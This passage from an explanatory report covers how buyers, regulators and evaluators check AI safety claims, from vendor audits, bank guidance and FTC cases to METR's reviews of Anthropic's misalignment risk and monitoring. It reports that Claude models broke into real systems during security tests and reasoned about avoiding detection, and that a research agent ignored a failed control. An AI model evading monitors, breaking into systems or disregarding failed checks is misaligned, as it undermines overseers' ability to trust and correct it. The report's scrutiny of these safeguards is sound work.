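The advice to businesses builds on that supposed fix. Chief executives read that Anthropic has repaired a bug for paying customers and that "nobody else has the same tool yet", although the same article mentions that Anthropic released the code. AI project leads read that the objection "we can't audit AI" has lost most of its force. The article also recommends asking every AI vendor about interpretability, which is sensible, but a buyer who believed the story would expect far too much from the answers.

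A better machine-written article, published by Machine Herald (2026) and credited to Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly traces the language problem to training data. But it makes a subtler mistake by presenting one sentence from Anthropic as two sources that agree. It cites the news site MarkTechPost as reporting that Claude was "internally thinking about how to avoid detection", then adds that Anthropic's page corroborates this. Those exact words are in Anthropic's summary, so MarkTechPost was presumably repeating them.

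An "AI-Generated" label helps only if readers know what to do with it. gentic.news puts one beside an error-reporting link on its article *Anthropic Trains Claude to Translate Its Own Activations Into Text*. The site promises "direct inspection of model reasoning", but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that an NLA could make its own inferences and describe things that aren't in the activation. Human journalists make the same mistake, and three articles are too few to show whether machines make it more often.

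### Could a false result end up in a safety product?

A product team looking for ideas might come across a false account, and so might an AI system that does research. One such system, Mechanist, chooses its hypotheses using a database of about 13,000 papers and blog posts on how AI models work. A language model extracted the findings from each document. The blog posts come mainly from the research pages of Anthropic and Goodfire, which both have a commercial interest in interpretability.

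Three people checked 100 of these records and found more than 90% accurate. If the sample was typical, up to about 1,300 records in the database could have contained an error, though the team then corrected the kinds of mistakes it had found. This check can confirm that a record matches its source, but not that the source is right. Mechanist also adds its own validated discoveries to the database, so a mistake that its tests missed could influence later experiments. Those experiments could also expose the mistake, unless the system ignores a failed control, as the agent with the unimportant circuit did.

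A company could take a similar path with less testing. If a start-up's founders read that an NLA had repaired a live product, they might build a repair tool and repeat the story to customers, who would have no reason to doubt it. It is plausible but unproven that a fabricated or misattributed result has led to a commercial safety tool this way. The problems with raxIT's nla-audit had a more ordinary cause. The company used Anthropic's real code and findings but relied on them for more than they could support. Exaggerating real research is also safer for a seller than exaggerating an invented result, because a customer who looks it up will find that it exists.

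## What do buyers and auditors check?

A company that buys a lie detector has one of the last chances to catch an unsupported claim before people rely on it. Buyers usually send the vendor a questionnaire, ask for security certificates and perhaps try the product for a few weeks. But most of these checks concern how the vendor runs its business, and a detector that performs no better than chance could pass them.

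### How organisations vet AI vendors

In 2023, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published a survey of 1,240 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million. About 78% of the organisations used AI tools from other companies, and a fifth of those did nothing to evaluate the tools' risks. Organisations that used seven methods of evaluation, such as audits and contract terms, were about twice as likely to uncover failures as those that used three (51% against 24%). The extra methods may not explain the whole difference, since organisations that use more of them probably also have more AI and therefore more failures to find.

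Questionnaires are the most common check. In 2020, the security company RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute surveyed 154 professionals who manage risks from outside suppliers. Of these, 84% used questionnaires, but only 14% were highly confident that the answers reflected what suppliers did. RiskRecon sells an alternative to questionnaires, and the survey was about security rather than AI. The problem is probably worse with AI, because a buyer who can judge an answer about passwords may not know what a good answer about interpretability probes looks like.

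In a 2025 article in the journal Health Affairs, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed survey answers from about 2,400 American hospitals. Of the hospitals that used AI or other predictive models, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these checks. Hospitals that bought their models were less likely to test them than hospitals that built their own, even though the buyers knew less about the models.

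City governments often have little power to demand evidence. Nari Johnson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven American cities. The cities used procurement procedures written long before AI, and some tools bypassed even those because they cost very little or came as free trials. The study is too small to show how common the problem is, but it suggests one way a city could end up using an untested tool without anyone deciding to trust it.

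Buyers could check more if they asked questions that require specific answers, such as "What share of harmless messages does the tool flag, and on whose data?" A vendor can truthfully answer yes to "Do you test your models for accuracy?" whatever the tests found.

### What regulators expect of banks

American banks have worked under more demanding expectations than most buyers. In 2011 two federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on "model risk", the danger of losing money through a model that is wrong or misused. The regulators expected banks to treat purchased models much like their own and to get test results from the vendor, along with evidence about the model's design, intended use and limitations. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank was expected to rely more on testing how the outputs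 changed with the inputs and on comparing the model with others. A bank had to validate its own use of the product even if the vendor's documents were excellent.

Regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still says that a bank should validate vendor products, either itself or through an outside party. Sound practice includes understanding the product's design, development data and performance, then comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance also keeps "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to bring about change.

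But the new text gives less detail on what vendors should hand over, and it isn't enforceable. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

The guidance includes interpretability as one way to validate a model. Where checking the theory behind a model isn't practical, a bank might use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". For a credit model, that could mean SHAP scores, which a dishonest vendor can manipulate and which can mislead honest users too. A bank that followed the rest of the guidance would also compare predicted defaults with actual ones, and SHAP scores can't replace that comparison.

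The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. A probe that scores each message seems to fit the guidance's definition of a model, but the chatbot it monitors is excluded. A natural language autoencoder is presumably excluded too, since it writes text. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the OCC promised to issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

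Later in 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic systems. The framework calls these systems "Super Intelligence", a term from an October executive order that covers everything previously called AI. Its sixteen components include testing, vendor risk and independent challenge. It suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more harm, so a simple agent that can move money may need closer attention than a sophisticated model that drafts internal documents. This is a sensible way to decide where to look, but most of the framework lists things that examiners or banks "may" consider.

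Smaller banks mostly deal with state regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, documents and risk levels that the regulators' umbrella group published in September. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that federal examiners had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June. So a bank that buys a detector should now expect examiners to ask about it. The bank's demands on its vendor will depend heavily on whether the examiner asks for error rates or just a policy document.

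### The sepsis model that hospitals bought

Hospitals have already seen the risk of relying on a vendor's accuracy figures. Hundreds of them used a model from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In its own documents, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in JAMA Internal Medicine. They ran the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 6,971 stays. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, or 67%. About 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, compared with nearly 7% of all stays, so a patient with an alert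 was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as a patient chosen at random.

Epic objected that the researchers hadn't first tuned the model to their hospital, as customers are supposed to do. That objection is reasonable for the threshold but less convincing for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic had also defined sepsis partly by billing codes, which record what a hospital charged for, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria.

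Fahad Kamran and colleagues, another Michigan team, reported in 2024 on the model's performance in about 77,000 patients. Its AUROC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test when someone suspects sepsis, it was 0.53, barely better than guessing. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors were already worried. A buyer who saw only the 0.87 would have overestimated how well the model could warn staff about sepsis before they suspected it.

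Epic's sepsis model was interpretable. It was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as a linear probe does, and Epic said that hospital administrators could see the formula. But reading the weights wouldn't have revealed that the model missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan. Somebody had to run it on patients and count the cases it missed. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

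### Why flagging 1% of good messages can be far too many

The sepsis model was built to detect something fairly common. Dangerous requests to a chatbot, or deliberate lies from one, are probably much rarer, so a detector with the same error rates would have a larger share of false alarms among its alerts.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad messages and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. A company processes 1,000,000 messages, of which 100 are bad. The detector catches 95 of the bad messages, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Of the 10,094 alarms, only about 0.94% are correct. If a person needs two minutes to review each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 42 eight-hour days.

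In general, if p is the share of messages that are bad, s is the share of bad messages that the detector catches and f is its false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are right = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)].

When bad messages are rare, improving s barely helps. A detector that caught all 100 would still be right in only 1% of its alarms. Reducing f makes a much bigger difference, as the same million messages show:

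| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

A second check can remove some of the false alarms. Suppose a slower tool rechecks every flagged message and still flags 90% of the bad ones but only 1% of the good ones. That would leave about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones. But this assumes that the two tools make unrelated mistakes, and both might easily flag a harmless short story about a bank robbery.

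For these reasons, a buyer needs more from the vendor than an accuracy figure or an AUROC. The figures to request are:

- the share of harmless messages that the detector flags, at the threshold the buyer will use and on traffic like the buyer's own
- the share of bad messages it catches at that same threshold, given separately for each kind that the buyer cares about
- the number of messages behind each figure, who labelled them, and how often the labellers disagreed
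- the expected number of alarms a day and the share that will be right, for a stated rate of bad messages
- the same results for a cheaper rival, such as a language model that just reads the text
- the versions of the detector and the chatbot that the vendor tested.

Vendors can't supply the rate of bad messages in the buyer's traffic, and often the buyer doesn't know it either. If one message in 10,000 is bad, someone would have to read about 30,000 random messages to find three. Calculating results for several plausible rates is better than accepting the rate the vendor used.

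Pilots have the same difficulty. A trial on 20,000 messages would include two bad ones on average, and about one such trial in seven would include none. The buyer would learn a lot about false alarms, since a 1% rate would produce about 200 of them, but almost nothing about what the detector misses. To measure misses, the buyer can plant messages it knows are bad. If the detector caught 95 of 100 planted messages, its true detection rate for messages of that kind would probably be between 89% and 98%. To support a claimed false alarm rate below 0.01%, a vendor would have to run about 30,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

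### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 certify

Many buyers never see such figures. They see logos on a vendor's "trust page" that refer to a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. Both involve an outside assessor, so buyers can easily take them as evidence that someone independent has tested the product.

| Document | What the assessor examines | What a buyer of a lie detector still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
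| SOC 2, Type I | Whether the vendor's controls are suitably designed on a given date | Whether staff follow them, and whether the detector works |
| SOC 2, Type II | Whether those controls also operated over a period, usually several months | Whether the detector works |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's system for managing information security | Whether the detector works |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing its AI | How accurate the detector is, and whether that is good enough |

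SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm gives its opinion on a vendor's controls, such as who can log in to the servers, how the company approves software changes and what it does after a breach. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity". Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and correctly, as the vendor intended. A detector could satisfy it by reliably computing a score and delivering it on time to the right customer, even if the score were too inaccurate to be useful.

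ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is more relevant because it is specifically about AI. A certified company must have an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, and make someone responsible for them. The standard's controls include defining and documenting how the company tests its AI. This helps because a company with no testing process is unlikely to know its error rates. However, the standard doesn't set a maximum error rate, and the certificate applies to the management system, not to any product. A vendor could follow its testing process, record an AUROC of 0.55, decide this was acceptable and keep its certificate.

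Both documents are useful, because a detector may read customers' private messages and a buyer should care how the vendor protects them. But a certificate for data protection isn't evidence that the detector works, and buyers can mistake one for the other much more easily when the same form asks about both.

### The allegations against Delve

Even a SOC 2 report's narrower claim, that the vendor has working security controls, is only as reliable as the audit behind it. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that sold software for getting through compliance audits quickly, of producing fake evidence. DeepDelver's post, *Delve*, alleged that the company hosted trust pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the claim that Delve sent customers to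 audit firms that rubber-stamped their reports. *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the alleged number of nearly identical SOC 2 reports at 493.

Delve denies this. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it says the reports resemble each other because the industry uses standard templates. That is plausible, because two companies with similar software may well have similar controls, but it wouldn't explain evidence of controls that didn't exist, if that part of the accusation is true. Infinity Compliance, a trade news publication, reports that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated". In a statement on 4 April, the company said that cybersecurity and forensic investigations had prevented it from commenting earlier. Infinity Compliance also reports that Delve has parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up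 programme that had backed it.

Some details changed as the story spread. Inc. lists Lovable, an AI coding company, among the clients that announced they were leaving Delve, but Lovable said it wasn't a customer. The introduction to *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) calls Delve an auditor, but Delve sold the software that gathered the evidence, and separate firms were supposed to judge it. This separation is the reason to have an audit, and the most serious allegation is that it had broken down.

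A buyer could have noticed some of the alleged problems by reading a report in full. If the report's description of the vendor's systems would fit any company, the buyer can ask what the auditor looked at and can contact the audit firm directly. This takes about an hour, which is better spent asking the vendor for its error rates if nobody has done so yet.

### New York's audits of hiring software

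New York City's Local Law 144 goes further than any certificate by requiring audits of what an AI product does. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool.

For each group, the auditor divides the share of people the tool selects by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 255 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 25.5% divided by 30%, or 0.85. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. These ratios show differences in selection rates, but they don't measure whether the tool finds people who can do the job. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group.

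In *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The students couldn't tell whether the employers without published audits were breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't count. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish.

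In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The state's auditors found 17 at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency mostly waited for complaints and received only two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain about it. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, about three-quarters of their calls went to the wrong place.

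DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. The city has a similar weakness in its own use of AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) describes a later state audit, which found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. An auditor who works from these reports will miss any tool that an agency leaves out.

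### What METR learned from the inside

The auditors in New York worked mostly from the outside. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had much more access to Anthropic, and its recent reviews show what an outsider can learn with that access. The reviews cover the company's overall safety rather than an interpretability product. But Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes several assurance claims, such as that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Like the claim that a chatbot is honest if a lie detector flags nothing, this claim is about problems that nobody has found.

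Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that claim for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would notice if the risk rose.

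The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful expert with only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring.

The terms of that review let Anthropic veto publication or remove any material. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed some wording and one piece of methodology, but none of their conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but it helps a great deal that the terms are public.

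Newer terms give METR more access and more freedom to publish. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), says the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

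Anthropic can remove non-public information, and it has used that right heavily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR may reveal that Anthropic has redacted something and whether a finding depends on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so the public knows roughly where the gaps are.

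In one case, the difference between the public and private versions came out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about this speed-up in August. Anthropic publicly described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but most readers would have pictured a number well below 1.97. The difference matters because METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

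Preparing evidence for outsiders can also help a company find its own mistakes. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff later came across a fourth, in transcripts the search had missed, while they were putting together material for METR, an outside organization. METR had not yet found anything at that point.

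### Is an evaluator like METR independent enough?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) criticized the comparison the same month in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

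The point about authority is hard to answer, and better terms won't fix it while they remain voluntary. The point about closeness is weaker than it looks, because METR has published conclusions critical of Anthropic. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered an earlier report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Friendly evaluators might still go easier on a company in ways nobody can see, and heavy redactions make this harder to rule out.

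Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that even a perfectly independent evaluator would have to rely largely on judgment, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. Accountants can verify a company's profits because they agree on what a profit is. If only the evaluator's verdict is public, other researchers can't challenge the reasoning or work out better standards. This seems right for claims like those in Anthropic's report, but it applies less to a product that detects phone numbers, where an evaluator could publish two error rates and a description of the test, and most readers would understand them.

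### Why vendors limit access, and what buyers can ask for instead

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious people or could be commercially sensitive, like details of training. Both reasons apply to detectors. Someone who has a copy of a probe can rewrite a harmful request until its score drops below the threshold, and a rival could copy a vendor's training data. Giving outsiders access also creates more places to steal from. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models, and in May attackers tried to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses.

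These are good reasons not to publish a detector's weights, but they don't justify refusing a test, because a buyer can measure error rates without seeing inside the product. The buyer collects and labels a few thousand messages, without showing the vendor the labels. The vendor's tool scores the messages, and the buyer uses half of them to choose a threshold and the other half to count mistakes. The vendor reveals only the scores, which every paying customer sees anyway. If the messages are private, the tool can run on the buyer's computers. The buyer should use fresh messages for the next test, in case the vendor has kept the old ones and trained on them.

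Vendors may also worry, as Epic did, that outsiders will test a product badly and publish an unfair result. The simplest answer is to agree on the settings beforehand and let the vendor publish a reply. A vendor that recommends tuning can tune the product itself, as long as it never sees the messages in the final test.

Checking claims about explanations requires access to the model's weights or to a tool that can adjust its features. To find out whether a "deception" feature has anything to do with deception, an evaluator has to change that feature and watch what the model does. A vendor could allow this for a few days on its own premises, under a confidentiality agreement. Without that access, the buyer can still buy the product as a detector and ignore the explanations.

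A test helps only one customer if the contract forbids publishing the results. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist David DeWitt published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle then banned its customers from publishing such comparisons, and other software companies copied the ban, which people still call a DeWitt clause. A buyer can look for one before signing and ask the vendor to remove it. If the vendor agrees, a hospital or bank could share its error rates with the next buyer, which would otherwise have to start again from the vendor's figures.

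## What happens legally when a safety claim is unsupported?

A vendor can refuse to show its test results to a customer, but it may have to show them to a regulator. In the United States, that regulator is usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a factual claim without evidence breaks this law even if the claim turns out to be true.

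### What an advertiser needs before making a claim

Advertisers must have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim about a product before the ad runs, a rule called substantiation that the FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement. The FTC reasons that a factual claim implies that the seller has good reason to believe it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller was guessing.

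The evidence a company needs depends on the ad and the product. A company that writes "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the tests or studies it mentions. Otherwise, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it's true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. Under these factors, a company would need much better evidence for claims about a lie detector that monitors a hospital's chatbot than for claims about one in a party game.

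If a company advertises in January that its detector catches 98% of lies but doesn't test it until March, the January ad breaks the law even if the test result is exactly 98%. The FTC may consider the March result when deciding whether to bring a case, and it thinks suing over a claim that has proved true is often inappropriate. But it won't wait for a company to run tests it should have run earlier.

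A safety claim that no outsider has verified can still be legal. The vendor's own tests can be a reasonable basis for the claim if they are good enough, unless the ad implies that someone independent ran them.

Advertisers need no evidence for claims that nobody could check. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2025) describes an objective claim as one that someone can measure or otherwise prove true or false. "Puffery" is the legal term for vague praise that no sensible buyer would take as fact. In 2000, a federal appeals court decided that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became misleading when it ran with ads comparing the company's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the ads affected what anyone bought.

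For an imaginary lie detector, the line might fall like this:

| Advertisement | Probable status | What the seller would need |
|---|---|---|
| "AI you can trust" | Puffery | Nothing |
| "Catches 98% of lies" | Factual | Good tests on the kinds of lies that customers would expect it to catch |
| "Independent tests prove it catches 98% of lies" | Factual | The same, from someone independent |
| "See what your chatbot is really thinking" | Unclear | It depends on what the intended customers would take it to mean |

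The last ad most resembles real marketing for interpretability tools. An engineer might read it as a loose description of a probe, while a hospital manager might expect an accurate account of the chatbot's reasons. FTC policy is to consider how a reasonable member of the intended audience would understand an ad, including what it implies, so the same sentence could need more evidence when a company aims it at managers.

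### Can a vendor rely on a research paper?

Many vendors would answer a demand for evidence by citing a paper, often a preprint. The best-known American case on advertising with scientific papers is about medicine for premature babies.

ONY and Chiesi Farmaceutici sold competing treatments for babies whose lungs weren't fully developed. Chiesi paid for a study of hospital records, and the doctors who wrote it up had worked as consultants for Chiesi. In a journal article, they reported that babies given ONY's drug were 49.6% more likely to die than babies given Chiesi's. Chiesi and its American distributor, Cornerstone, publicized the findings in a press release and promotional materials. ONY sued, arguing that the doctors had left out data on how long the babies stayed in the hospital, which would have shown that Chiesi's patients were healthier to begin with.

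ONY lost its case, *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013). Judge Lynch explained that conclusions about an unsettled scientific question are in principle verifiable, but the law treats them more like opinions because other scientists are better placed than a court to judge them. This protection applies only if the data are not fraudulent, the authors describe their data and methods accurately, and the scientific disagreement is genuine. It also helped that the article disclosed the study's weaknesses and Chiesi's funding. The claim over the promotional materials failed because ONY never alleged that they misstated the article. Lynch called this a "much easier case" than one about materials that distorted a paper's findings.

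An AI vendor could use this ruling only if it quoted research carefully. Apollo Research, for example, reported excellent results for its deception probe but judged that they weren't enough for a robust defence against deception. A vendor that repeated both statements would probably be safe from a competitor's lawsuit in New York. The ruling would hardly help a vendor that wrote "research shows that our detector catches 99% of lies", because Apollo didn't test the vendor's product or reach that conclusion.

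Preprints are less certain to get the same protection. The conditions don't mention peer review, but Lynch's reasoning relies on scientists arguing with each other in journals, "ideally" peer-reviewed ones. A company blog post that is both the research and the advertisement is further from what the court was considering.

Other lawyers doubted from the start that the ruling would reach far. Tushnet (2013), who writes a blog about advertising law, thought courts might limit it to claims made to specialists. Morrison, in *Fifth Circuit Clarifies the Law on False Advertising Involving “Scientific Debates”*, considers the central holding sound but the language too sweeping. Another appeals court took a narrower view in 2014. PlastiPure had told customers in a sales brochure that a rival's plastic, Eastman's Tritan, could release chemicals that act like oestrogen. In its defence, PlastiPure argued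 that this was a scientific controversy. The court upheld a jury's verdict against PlastiPure because it had made the claim in commercial advertising, without the context a scientific paper would give.

Both cases were between competitors, and neither limits the FTC's power to ask for evidence. Customers can't sue under the federal law used in those cases, and no private party can sue under the FTC's own law. An American hospital that bought a useless detector would have to rely on its contract, state law or proof of fraud.

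### Workado, Evolv and IntelliVision

The FTC case most like a dispute over a lie detector involves Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as over 98% accurate. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the underlying model could accurately classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing content. On non-academic text written by AI, the model was right about 53% of the time.

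This is the same failure that researchers found in deception probes. The allegation shows that a high score on the wrong kind of data doesn't count as a reasonable basis. An FTC press release describes 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content. If the official analysis is right that all the texts came from AI, 53% is the share of AI texts that the tool caught. It doesn't measure how often the tool mistook human writing for AI, so it doesn't establish whether the tool did better than chance.

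Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that Workado settled and that the order became final on 28 August 2025. Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any future claim about how well its detectors work. It must also email customers about the settlement and, within a day of making a claim, post a description of its evidence on the product's web page. Most of these duties last 20 years. Buyers of interpretability tools would find the posting requirement very useful, but no general rule requires other vendors to do this.

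The terms don't include a fine because the FTC usually can't impose one for a first deceptive claim of this kind, although breaking an order afterwards can cost more than $50,000 per violation. A company could therefore decide that it's cheaper to exaggerate until the FTC notices.

Evolv sold AI weapon scanners to schools. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless objects such as laptops and water bottles. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. After the school made the scanner more sensitive, about half of its alarms were false, according to the complaint. The BBC had earlier reported that the scanner missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs during an outside test, and that the public version of the test report left this out. Evolv settled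 without admitting wrongdoing and had to let some schools cancel their contracts, which probably helped the schools more than a corrected advertisement would have.

A week later, the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, which claimed that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias and among the most accurate on the market. The FTC alleged that the software's error rates in government tests differed by sex and region of birth, and that none of the company's algorithms ranked among the 100 best. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of them. IntelliVision settled too. A claim that software is free of bias resembles a claim that a model is honest, because both rule out a whole class of problems. The FTC could still challenge the bias claim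 using ordinary error rates for different groups.

The FTC is willing to act on claims made to organisations, not only to shoppers. IntelliVision's software went into other companies' products, and the customers in the Evolv complaint were schools.

### Pieces and its hallucination rate

Texas used state consumer protection law against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General said that Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, and that this and similar figures were "likely inaccurate".

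Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement. In a statement quoted in *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* (Becker's Hospital Review), the company said that the state's press release "dangerously misrepresents" the agreement. No court ruled on the error rate, and Texas didn't publish its own, so outsiders can't tell whether Pieces' figure was accurate.

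To show with 95% confidence that severe hallucinations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 random summaries without finding a severe hallucination. If a doctor spent five minutes on each summary, that would take 25,000 hours. A company could use another AI model to check them, but it would then need evidence that this model rarely misses one.

A reader would also need to know what "severe" means. Pieces also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, the same figure as 1 in 100,000 but with a different label. If Pieces advertises such a metric, the agreement requires it to explain what the metric means and how it was calculated, or to hire an independent auditor. Pieces could meet this requirement by advertising no metrics, which would leave hospitals with even less information. It must also tell customers about known and foreseeable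 harmful uses.

### Claims to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, brought its first cases over false AI claims in March 2024, against two small investment advisers. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments, but it had never built that ability. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's marketing rule is similar to the FTC's. It requires an adviser to have a reasonable basis for believing that it could substantiate a factual claim if the SEC asked.

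Later cases show that the rules against misleading investors also apply to companies that don't manage anyone's money. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, then a listed company, had misled investors about its AI for taking orders at drive-through restaurants, which needed human help with most orders. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, of raising over $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed most of the purchases by hand.

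These cases were fairly simple because investigators could find out whether the technology existed or who was doing the work. A start-up that tells investors it can "decode" a model's reasoning has probably built a real tool, and the dispute would be about what its output means.

### The 2026 investigations and lawsuits

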